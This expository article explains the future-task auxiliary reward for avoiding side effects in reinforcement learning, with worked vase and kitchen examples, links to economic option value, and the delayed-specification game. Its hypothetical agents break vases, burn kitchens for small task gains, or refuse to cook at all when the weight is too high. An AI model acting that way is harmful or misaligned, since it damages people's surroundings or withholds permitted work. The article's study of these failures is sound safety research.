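# Rewarding agents for keeping future tasks achievable

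## Side effects and the model of an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward set by its designer. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task does not require and its designers would not want. The standard example is a robot that is rewarded for carrying a box across a room and breaks a vase in its path. One family of remedies adds an auxiliary reward to the reward for the current task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete tasks the agent might receive later. The agent loses some of this future-task reward whenever it makes one of those tasks impossible.

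### Why a list of prohibitions falls short

The robot breaks the vase even when it works exactly as built, because the vase stands on the shortest route and the reward depends only on the box. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains more generally that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the other aspects, so the agent may do major damage to them for even a tiny gain on its task.

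Subtracting reward for a broken vase stops the robot from breaking the vase, but as Amodei and colleagues point out, the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a suite of small test environments, also lists scratched furniture and collisions with people. In practice, designers add such penalties one at a time, after watching what the agent does, so they miss side effects that nobody foresaw or observed.

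Each entry on the list also needs exceptions. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when it is clapping. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that knocking over a vase is acceptable on the way to saving someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. Some side effects are also unavoidable. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug. If there is no other route, an absolute ban on dirtying rugs would prevent the robot from completing its task.

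Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) grant in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that hand-written penalties can still be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments. They work less well as the environments grow more varied and complex. There is also some reason to expect that a general rule could do better than a list of penalties. Knocking over furniture is bad in a wide variety of tasks, so a rule that a painting robot needs will probably serve a cleaning robot too.

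The difficulty resembles the frame problem, an old puzzle from the branch of AI that represents the world in formal logic. A programmer who writes down what each action changes must also write down what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the two rules establish that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Each gap of this kind needs a further rule, called a "frame axiom", and a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules, almost all of them obvious.

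According to Krakovna and colleagues, the designer of a reward has the same burden, since she has to think of every aspect of the environment that the agent should leave alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that logicians have more or less solved the technical frame problem by formalising a default: assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. That default helps predict what an action will change, but a robot can predict exactly that it will break the vase and still break it. The designer needs a default about what the robot *should* leave unchanged, which must be strong enough to alter the robot's route but still allow changes that the task requires.

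### A small room as a Markov decision process

Such a default has to influence the agent's choices, and the standard model of those choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). We can illustrate its parts with a toy room of eight squares, in two rows of four. The robot starts in the top left square, and its goal is the top right square. The vase is in the square just to the right of the start.

- A *state* is a complete description of the room at one moment: here, which square the robot occupies and whether the vase is whole. There are fifteen states, seven with a whole vase and eight with a broken one (the robot cannot share a square with a whole vase). The initial state $s_0$ has the robot at the top left and the vase whole.
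- The *actions* are to move one square up, down, left or right, or to stay put.
- The *transition function* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In this room every probability is 0 or 1. If the robot moves right from its starting place, it ends up in the vase's square with the vase in pieces, and no action ever leads from a broken vase to a whole one.
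- The *reward* $r(s)$ is 1 when the robot stands in the goal square, in whatever condition the vase may be, and 0 everywhere else. The task ends at the goal.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that the agent reaches after $n$ steps counts $\gamma^n$ times its face value. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at each step, that the task simply stops.

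"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything about the past that matters later, so it contains the vase's condition as well as the robot's position.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The *optimal value* $V^*(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ when the agent follows the best possible policy. For a task with a single goal worth 1, it takes a simple form:

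$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N(s)}\right]$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach the goal from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance events. The toy room has no chance events, so the average is not needed there.

The straight route, through the vase, takes three moves, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The detour through the lower row takes five moves and is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. So $V^*(s_0) = 0.729$, and the optimal policy breaks the vase. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.999$, also breaks it, because the straight route is worth about 0.997 and the detour about 0.995. This difference of about 0.002 is an example of the "tiny gain" that Amodei and colleagues describe.

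Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 again and the designer adds a hand-written penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase. The penalty falls one step into the future, so it lowers the value of the straight route by $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, to 0.549. The detour is worth 0.590, so the robot takes it. If there is also a lamp in the lower row and the designer leaves it out of the reward, the detour is still worth 0.590, and the robot goes through the lamp to avoid the vase.

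### A reward for being able to return

A general rule might penalise change itself. The naive version penalises the agent according to the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues consider this version and reject it, objecting among other things that the result depends heavily on how the designer describes the state. A spinning fan, for example, could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point about the frame problem by inventing a property. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of things.

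Reversibility avoids the choice of a distance, because it depends only on whether the agent can still get back to where it started. The idea comes from work on safe exploration, which tries to keep a learning agent from damaging itself or its surroundings while it experiments. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) noted that the usual guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Most physical systems violate this assumption, because they would break before the agent had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restricted the agent to policies that preserve its ability to recover. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard (computationally intractable in general), so their algorithm finds a safe policy that may not be the best one.

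Eysenbach and colleagues made the idea practical for larger problems by having the agent learn how to undo its own work. Their method trains two policies together, a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for getting back to the start. If the reset policy assigns a value below a threshold to an action that the forward policy proposes, the algorithm blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. When the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening the time to a solution. A simulated puck-pushing robot reached the same final reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets.

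That method works by veto. Krakovna and colleagues treat the same idea as an auxiliary reward: the agent earns more, the better its ability to return to the initial state. Formally, this is the optimal value of one extra task whose goal state (the state that a task asks the agent to reach) is $s_0$. In the toy room, suppose that the designer pays it once, on arrival at the goal square, with a weight $\beta = 0.5$. After the detour, the way back takes five moves, so the ability to return is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. After the straight route it is worth 0, because no sequence of moves leads to a room with a whole vase. The totals are then:

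- detour: $0.590 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0.590) \approx 0.765$
- straight route: $0.729 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.729$

The robot now goes around the vase, although the reward has no term for vases. If the weight is below about 0.4, the robot takes the straight route again. The same few lines would protect a socket or a wall, provided that a safe route exists and the damage is permanent.

### The egg and the kitchen

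If the robot worked in a kitchen and broke an egg, it could not return to the initial state, so its ability to return would be worth 0. The same would be true if it burned the kitchen down. The reward for reversibility therefore penalizes both equally, and Krakovna and colleagues make the same criticism with the example of one broken vase and a hundred. This hardly mattered for the original purpose, because an engineer who wants fewer trips to the laboratory floor can reasonably treat irreversible states much alike when each one requires a trip. But the reward is far too coarse to measure harm to the surroundings.

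The second fault follows from the first. Suppose the robot is asked for an omelette, which it cannot make without breaking eggs. A careful method takes twelve steps and ends with the stove off, while a careless one takes ten and ends with the kitchen on fire. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the task reward is worth about 0.282 by the careful method and 0.349 by the careless one. Both methods break the eggs irreversibly, so the reversibility reward adds $\beta \times 0$ to each, and the agent prefers the careless method to the careful one for every value of $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ can only strengthen the incentive to leave the eggs unbroken. A strict reversibility constraint would forbid the omelette, however large the task reward. Once the task itself requires something irreversible, the agent has no further incentive to avoid other irreversible damage.

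The problem also occurs in a test environment from the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite, where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Pushing it to the right is clearly better, but even then the agent cannot restore the exact initial state, because after pushing the box back it is on the wrong side of it. Both pushes therefore count as irreversible and incur the maximum penalty. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, this penalty failed to steer the agent to the safe push.

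### The next task in the same room

Eysenbach and colleagues had a practical reason to protect the initial state. The robot had to attempt the same task again, and otherwise somebody would have to put everything back by hand. A real room stays as the robot left it. This problem hardly arises in a simulator, because the program restores the room after every attempt, including any vase the robot broke.

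Krakovna and colleagues built their 2020 proposal on this observation. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, starting from the state the current task left. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. Amodei and colleagues had expressed a similar view, describing side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people's interests and remarking that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

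In this view, the reversibility reward is a special case with only one later task, "restore the initial state", which is either still possible or lost. This explains both faults in the kitchen. Breaking the eggs rules out the only task that counts, and after that the robot has nothing left to lose. If many later tasks count, breaking the eggs rules out only some of them. The robot could still boil water or wash the pan, and a fire would prevent both, so it still has a reason to avoid starting one. Defining side effects then becomes a matter of defining the tasks that might come next. Krakovna and colleagues call this the simpler problem, and how simple it is depends on which tasks the designer includes and how much weight each gets.

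## The future-task reward

People could give an agent any number of later tasks in the same room. Krakovna and colleagues simplify this to a sequence of two tasks, the current one and a future one that the agent does not yet know. During the current task, the agent estimates how well it could do on various possible future tasks if it started one of them from the present state. The better it could do, the more auxiliary reward it receives.

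### The procedure and the formula

At each time step $T$ of the current task, with the environment in state $s_T$, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The current task may end at this step. It certainly ends if $s_T$ is a terminal state, such as the robot's goal square. In any other state it ends with probability $1-\gamma$, because the proposal reads the discount factor as the chance that the task continues.
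2. If the task ends, the agent draws a new task $i$ from the future-task distribution $F$, which gives each possible task a probability $F(i)$. The new task has a single goal state $g_i$. Reaching it earns 1, and every other state earns 0.
3. The new task starts from $s_T$, the state that the agent has left behind.
4. If the best policy for the new task needs $N$ steps to reach $g_i$, the agent counts the reward as $\gamma^N$.

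The future task exists only in this calculation. The agent adds the result to its ordinary reward, takes its next action in the current task and repeats the calculation in the next state.

Averaging over the chance events gives the formula:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here $V_i^*(s)$ is the optimal value of future task $i$ from state $s$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to its goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal the agent is sure to reach in two steps is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the agent reaches the goal in two steps half the time and otherwise never does, the goal is worth 0.405. The sum $\sum_i F(i) V_i^*(s)$ is the agent's average ability to complete future tasks from state $s$. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the goal, so $F(i) = 1/|\mathcal{S}|$, where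 $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the future task matters relative to the current one. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that side effects would not matter in an environment where no further task could follow, a case that corresponds to $\beta = 0$.

When there are too many possible tasks to add up, the algorithm averages over a sample of them. Krakovna and colleagues used ten tasks in their experiments. Their pseudocode discounts the future reward by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts from the start of the *current* task. To match the formula, an implementation must restart the count when the future task begins. Otherwise the time spent on the current task lowers the auxiliary reward twice.

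The formula requires the agent to know which state it is in and how far each goal is from there. One reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked why anyone who had optimal policies for every possible goal would still have trouble specifying a reward. But knowing how to reach every state of a room does not tell the robot which of them people want. Schimpf and Fluri raise a more practical difficulty in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*: the agent has to explore to learn how far away each goal is. What it learns in a test environment may not carry over to the real one, and if it explores in the real one, it is not guaranteed to avoid side effects until it has finished learning.

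### Why D changes at the end of the task

The factor $D(s)$ is 1 in a terminal state and $1-\gamma$ in every other state. This is the probability that the current task ends in $s$, given that it has lasted that long. The agent also discounts whatever it receives at step $T$ by $\gamma^T$. On a path of $n$ steps, the auxiliary rewards therefore carry these weights:

$$(1-\gamma),\quad \gamma(1-\gamma),\quad \ldots,\quad \gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma),\quad \gamma^n$$

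These weights are the probabilities that the task ends at step 0, step 1 and so on up to step $n$, and they add up to 1 for a path of any length. The total auxiliary reward is thus $\beta$ times the ability that the agent can expect to have left when its task ends.

Without $D$, the agent would have a reason to delay finishing the task. Suppose its average ability is 0.81 in every state and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it received the full $0.81\beta$ at every step, finishing the task in six steps would earn it a total auxiliary reward of about $4.2\beta$, while standing still forever would earn it $8.1\beta$. With $D$, both earn a total of $0.81\beta$.

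*Be Considerate* (2021) writes the reward separately for terminal and non-terminal states, and also considers the case $\gamma = 1$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is then 0, so the agent receives auxiliary reward only at the end of the task.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are ten possible goal states, all equally likely, and that five of them need an intact vase. (The proportion is close to that in the toy room, where seven of the fifteen states have a whole vase.) Every goal that the agent can still reach is two steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The average ability is then:

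- with the vase intact: $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.81$
- with the vase broken: $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.405$

The current task gives a reward of 1 on completion. The agent can finish it in four steps by a short path that breaks the vase at step 2, or in six steps by a longer path that leaves it intact.

On the long path the ability is 0.81 throughout. The weights add up to 1, so the auxiliary total is $0.81\beta$. On the short path the vase is whole at steps 0 and 1, which together have a weight of $0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19$. It is broken from step 2 onwards, and those steps have the remaining weight of 0.81. The auxiliary total is therefore $\beta(0.19 \times 0.81 + 0.81 \times 0.405) \approx 0.482\beta$. Adding the reward for the task itself gives:

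- short path: $0.9^4 + 0.482\beta \approx 0.656 + 0.482\beta$
- long path: $0.9^6 + 0.81\beta \approx 0.531 + 0.81\beta$

The short path gives about 0.125 more reward for the current task and about $0.328\beta$ less for future tasks. Both paths give the same total reward at $\beta \approx 0.38$, and when $\beta$ is higher, the agent goes around the vase.

| $\beta$ | Short path | Long path | The agent's choice |
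|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.531 | breaks the vase |
| 0.2 | 0.752 | 0.693 | breaks the vase |
| 0.38 | 0.839 | 0.839 | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.936 | goes around |
| 1 | 1.138 | 1.341 | goes around |

The threshold depends on the discount factor. In this example it equals $2(1-\gamma^2)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls to about 0.04. With a discount factor this high, the agent loses little by taking two extra steps, so a small weight is enough to make it take them. The threshold also depends on when the damage happens. If the short path broke the vase only at its last step, the threshold would rise to about 0.47, because the task might well have ended before the vase broke.

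### Reversibility as a single future task

The reward for reversibility is the case of this formula in which $F$ gives probability 1 to the goal state $s_0$ and 0 to everything else. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) also treats it as a special case of the future-task reward.

In the kitchen, no weight on this reward could get the agent to choose the careful twelve-step omelette over the ten-step one that ended in a fire. Now suppose again that ten goals are equally likely, each two steps away while the agent can still reach it. Two of them need unbroken eggs, and none survives a fire. Both methods break the eggs at the first step, which lowers the average ability from 0.81 to 0.648, and the careless one starts the fire at its last step, which lowers it to 0. The totals, with the option of not cooking at all, are:

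- careful omelette: $0.282 + 0.664\beta$
- careless omelette: $0.349 + 0.438\beta$
- no omelette: $0.81\beta$

The careful method now beats the careless one when $\beta$ is above about 0.29. Under a uniform $F$, the initial state is still one of the possible goals, so the agent loses some reward whenever it makes returning to that state impossible. But that goal has a weight of only $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, and most of the penalty for a fire comes from the other goals that the fire makes unreachable.

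### How large to make β

The kitchen example also puts an upper limit on $\beta$. Above about 1.94, the agent does best by leaving the eggs alone. Another reviewer raised this danger in a question to Krakovna and colleagues, noting that an agent that might need its eggs for a cake later could end up never making breakfast. The solution has to be a $\beta$ high enough to prevent the fire and low enough to permit the omelette.

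Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its current task. They tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000, each roughly three times the one before. In the kitchen example, this procedure would reject 3, because the agent does not cook, and settle on 1, where it makes the omelette carefully. On AXRP, Krakovna described the same method as starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent begins to do something. She called it ad hoc and warned that a large step could skip the useful range, as going straight from 3 to 0.1 would in the kitchen.

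The useful range may also be empty. Suppose the careful omelette took 25 steps instead of 12. It would then be worth only about 0.072 as a task, and no value of $\beta$ would make it the best choice. The agent would burn the kitchen for any $\beta$ below about 0.94 and do nothing above that. The rule of taking the highest $\beta$ at which the agent completes its task would then select 0.3, the only value on the list at which the agent makes an omelette, and a designer who checked only for the omelette would not notice that the agent had burned the kitchen.

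The method has this weakness because it adds the reward for ability to the reward for the task, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any loss of ability. If the task in the vase example paid 10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.38 to 3.8. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this kind of auxiliary reward with a constraint, which first rules out unacceptable harm to others and then lets the agent pursue its objective among the remaining options. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps a weighted penalty for side effects but adjusts the weight while the agent operates, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. This reduces the guesswork in choosing a weight, but someone still has to define a violation.

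### Rewarding ability or penalising its loss

A designer could also start from a reference level of ability and subtract reward for any shortfall. Write $A(s)$ for the average ability in state $s$ and $A_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference level. The auxiliary reward is then:

$$-\beta\, D(s)\,\left[A_{\text{ref}} - A(s)\right]$$

If the reference level is fixed, this produces the same behaviour as the future-task reward. The weights on the auxiliary rewards add up to 1 on every path, so the new term lowers every path's total by exactly $\beta A_{\text{ref}}$ without changing their ranking. In the vase example, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference level of 0.81, the long path scores 0.531 and the short path 0.492, compared with 0.936 and 0.897 under the original formula. The long path scores 0.039 higher in both cases.

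The factor $D$ is necessary for this result. If the designer penalized the shortfall at full weight $\beta$ on every step, the agent could reduce the total penalty by finishing sooner, and a constant reference level would no longer cancel out. The penalty must also become a bonus when ability rises above the reference level. The future-task reward rewards the agent for new options, which a penalty that stops at zero does not do.

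The reference level may change over time, provided that the agent cannot influence it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proves this for a related model in which the agent has a fixed chance at each step of learning its true goal. The reference in this model is the ability the agent would have had by that step if it had followed a fixed policy from the start. The agent's actions don't affect this number, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best. The equivalence no longer holds when the reference depends on the agent's earlier actions, as it does in some methods that compare the agent with a default course of action.

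### Can single goal states stand in for every task?

In the formula, every future task is to reach a particular state, which earns a reward of 1. This keeps the mathematics simple, since a task's value depends only on the distance to its goal. Most real tasks are more complicated, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that they can often be broken down into simple ones. In their example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also carry out a task that involves both.

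This should work as long as the agent does nothing irreversible. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent can return to an earlier state in $k$ steps. It can then do any task it could have done from that state, only $k$ steps later. If the task has no negative rewards, the agent keeps at least a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the value it had there, however complicated the task is. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 2$, that is 81 per cent.

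The breakdown into simple goals becomes important once the agent can no longer return, and then it can fail. Suppose the kitchen has two eggs and $F$ contains two equally likely tasks, "serve a fried egg" and "serve a boiled egg", each of which takes two steps. The agent's average ability is 0.81. If it drops one egg, it can still do either task, so its average ability stays at 0.81 and it loses no reward, but it can no longer serve both dishes at the same breakfast. The two vases do not cause this problem, because filling one with flowers does not use up the other.

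Adding the combined task to $F$ fixes this problem. If serving both dishes takes four steps and the three tasks are equally likely, dropping an egg lowers the average ability from about 0.76 to 0.54. In the original proposal, a goal state describes the whole kitchen, so a uniform $F$ over all states already includes states with both dishes on the table. But a sample of ten tasks may easily leave those states out, and so may a designer's handwritten list, since ten dishes allow 1,023 possible menus.

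Other tasks concern what the agent does along the way and have no final state to reach. For example, suppose a robot stands in a ring-shaped corridor of eight squares, so the farthest square is four steps away. A door just beyond that farthest square jams shut permanently. The robot can still reach every square as quickly as before by choosing the right direction, so if goals specify only its position, the jammed door does not reduce the reward. Yet the robot can no longer patrol the whole ring in one direction. If goals are complete states, the robot loses every goal that requires a working door, but the size of that loss depends on how many such states there are, regardless of whether anyone ever wants a patrol.

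On AXRP, Krakovna described reaching a single state as a special case of satisfying a reward function, so a designer could widen $F$ to include more general rewards, such as one for each clockwise step the robot takes around the ring. Even the wider $F$ would not cover every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, in some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the present state and action) can express.

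For a robot on the ring, the instruction "patrol in either direction, but never turn back" is a simple example. If a Markov reward made both the clockwise and the anticlockwise patrol optimal, both moves would be optimal on every square, so a robot that shuffled back and forth between two squares would also be optimal. The designer can solve this by adding the robot's last direction of travel to the state, because the reward can then penalise turning back.

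## Why a goal that is not yet known gives options a value

The future-task reward gives an agent credit for abilities that its current task does not need. The case for this assumes that people will later give the agent another goal, that it will learn the goal in time to act on it, that it cannot undo some of the things it might do before then, and that it will pursue the goal competently once it knows it. If all four assumptions hold, the agent can do better by keeping options open, even though it has no use yet for any particular one.

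### One egg and two possible orders

Suppose a robot cook has one egg left and cooking takes no time. A customer will want the egg either fried or boiled, with equal probability, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for serving the right dish.

If the robot cooks the egg now, it has to guess the order, so its expected reward is 0.5. If it waits one step for the order, it is sure to earn 1, but the delay discounts that reward to $\gamma$. Waiting is therefore better whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the raw egg is worth 0.9 and a cooked one only 0.5.

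The gain comes from choosing after the order instead of before it. Write $R(a)$ for the reward from dish $a$, which depends on the order. Leaving the delay aside, the two values are:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = 0.5, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a R(a)\right] = 1$$

The second number can never be smaller than the first, because a robot that knows the order can still cook whatever it would have cooked without knowing. The discount factor determines how much value the robot loses by waiting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it should wait up to six steps for an order (worth 0.531) but not seven (0.478). The gain from waiting also depends on how uncertain the order is. If 95 per cent of customers want a fried egg, frying one now is worth 0.95, while waiting even one step is worth at most 0.9.

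### Preference for flexibility

Economists encountered the same trade-off in long-range planning. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, describes an early paper, Koopmans (1962), *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, as an attempt to formalise a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. At the meeting, Koopmans gave the example of a planner who builds machinery that can make many kinds of goods, although more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner knew what people would need. He thought the idea mattered in practice but was hard to formalise, and said that his own speculations had not gone very far.

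Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, raised this problem in control theory. He observed that people in 1973 no longer judged American energy policy by the criteria of 1953. Yet planners tend to optimise at every review as though their present preferences were final, a procedure he called "assumed permanence". This spares them from modelling how opinions change, but it can commit them early to something that is hard to reverse. He noted that a decision maker may therefore reject the "optimal" plan for one that scores worse by present preferences but is easier to adjust. An agent with $\beta = 0$ follows assumed permanence, since it acts as though its current task were the last.

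*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gives the formal treatment that later work builds on. Kreps considers a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. She has a preference for flexibility if she finds every menu at least as good as any shorter menu made from the same items. She may also strictly prefer a menu with both fried and boiled eggs to each menu with only one of them. She would have no reason to if she already knew what she would want, because the longer menu would then be worth exactly as much as its better dish.

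Kreps proved that such choices, given one further consistency condition, look as if the person were uncertain about her future tastes. (The condition is that if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either.) The value of a menu $M$ can then take the form:

$$V(M) = \sum_k w(k)\, \max_{x \in M} U(x, k)$$

Here $k$ is a taste the customer might turn out to have, $w(k)$ is its weight, and $U(x,k)$ is how much she would value item $x$ if she had that taste. If she is equally likely to want either egg dish, the menu with both is worth 1 and each single-dish menu is worth 0.5.

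The average ability in the future-task reward has the same structure. If $V_i^\pi(s)$ is the value of task $i$ from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, then:

$$\sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s) = \sum_i F(i)\, \max_\pi V_i^\pi(s)$$

Here, possible tasks take the place of possible tastes, and the menu is everything the agent could do from state $s$. Breaking a vase removes items from that menu.

A dish is either on Kreps's menu or not, whereas a goal in the future-task sum loses value gradually as it gets farther away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.349, so the agent can lose auxiliary reward by walking away from a vase as well as by breaking it. Kreps's formula also allows a person to care more about her dish when she has one taste than when she has another. In the future-task reward, success on any task is worth 1, so only $F$ can make one task count for more than another. Doubling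 the value of success on a task would have the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight $F(i)$, so a designer can use $F(i)$ to express how much a task matters as well as how likely it is.

Kreps and the designer also reason in opposite directions. Kreps infers tastes that would explain a person's choices, while the designer derives the agent's choices from $F$. Inferring tastes is harder because different sets of tastes can explain the same choices in Kreps's model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained an essentially unique set of future preferences by giving the person a richer collection of menus to choose from. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combined her choice of menu with her later choices from it, which also identifies the probabilities of those preferences. In principle,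 a designer could infer some of $F$ from what people choose, although these results concern a person's expectations about herself, not her plans for a robot.

Finally, Kreps's person changes her menu only once, while an agent in an MDP changes its menu with every action and earns reward as it goes. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to decisions of this kind, such as how much to consume and save. It expresses the value of flexibility through Bellman equations, which define the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it.

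### The price of an irreversible decision

Kreps's model of menus shows why options have value but does not measure the value lost when one is closed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) had done so five years earlier. Both papers examine when to develop wild land if development is permanent and its later effects are uncertain.

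Suppose a planner can develop a valley now, develop it in a second period or leave it wild. Developing it now brings a known benefit $B_1$ in the first period. In the second period, a developed valley brings a benefit of 6 or a loss of 4 with equal probability, for an average benefit of 1. A wild valley counts as 0 in both periods.

| | Value of waiting | Value of developing now | Develop now if |
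|---|---|---|---|
| The planner learns nothing more | 1 | $B_1 + 1$ | $B_1 > 0$ |
| The planner learns the outcome before the second period | 3 | $B_1 + 1$ | $B_1 > 2$ |

If the planner expects to learn nothing more, she will develop the valley eventually, so she may as well start now. If she will learn the outcome, she can wait and develop only in the good case, which is worth $0.5 \times 6 = 3$. Waiting is worth 2 more than it would be without the prospect of learning, and this difference is the *quasi-option value* of preserving the valley.

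Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher introduced this quantity as a shadow tax on development. The tax corrects the decision of a planner who works with today's averages and forgets that she will know more later. If the planner already takes the later information into account, adding the tax would count the same benefit twice. The future-task reward similarly corrects the behavior of an agent whose task reward leaves out the possibility of another task.

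Even with the tax, the planner should develop the valley now if $B_1$ is 3, although development is irreversible and she could have learned more by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) point out in *Option Value* that the result does not require the planner to dislike risk. The extra value arises because the average of the best outcomes is at least as high as the best average outcome.

In the same paper, Fisher and Hanemann estimate the value for a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain region of Mexico, and breeders might use it to develop a perennial crop. With the numbers they assumed, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion if the land was developed and only $0.763 billion if it was preserved. Even so, the option to preserve it was worth $0.328 billion, because research might show that the plant was worth much more than expected. Developing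 the land immediately would make sense only if its present benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

### The delayed-specification game

Turner and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of an agent and its designer. The model is a kind of *assistance game*, in which a human knows the true reward function and the agent, which is supposed to maximise it, starts with only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible reward functions.

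The game proceeds as follows.

1. Nature draws the true reward function $R$ from $\mathcal{D}$ and shows it to the human.
2. The agent acts without knowing $R$. The human does nothing, and the agent has no other way to learn about $R$.
3. At a random time $t$, the human tells the agent the whole of $R$. The agent's behaviour has no influence on when this happens.
4. From then on, the agent follows the best policy for $R$.

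The agent's score is the discounted true reward from the start of the game, including the steps before it knew $R$. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to a driver who has no passenger yet and waits where many passengers are likely to appear. They acknowledge that the game's model of the human is simplistic.

Only the agent's behaviour before time $t$ remains to be decided. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward in state $s$ over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$ be the average optimal value. The expected score is then:

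$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right]$$

Until the revelation, the agent can do no better than collect reward that is good on average. At the revelation, it receives the value of being able to pursue whatever $R$ turns out to be. (Turner and colleagues write the second part in terms of POWER, a normalised version of $\bar V$.)

In general, the best policy depends on how long the agent has already waited. It becomes much simpler if the human reveals $R$ with the same probability $p$ at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should then maximise this reward in every state, with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$:

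$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

The proof counts how often each part of the score arises. The agent is still waiting after step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, and in that case it collects $\bar R(s_i)$. The revelation comes exactly at step $i$ with probability $p(1-p)^{i-1}$, and in that case the agent receives $\bar V(s_i)$. If we add up these contributions and take out the common factor, the expected score is:

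$$\bar R(s_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{i-1}\gamma^i \left[(1-p)\,\bar R(s_i) + p\,\bar V(s_i)\right]$$

The bracket is $R'(s_i)$. Each step multiplies the bracket's weight by another $(1-p)\gamma$, which is the new discount factor. The agent cannot change $\bar R(s_0)$, so the policy that maximises $R'$ also maximises the score.

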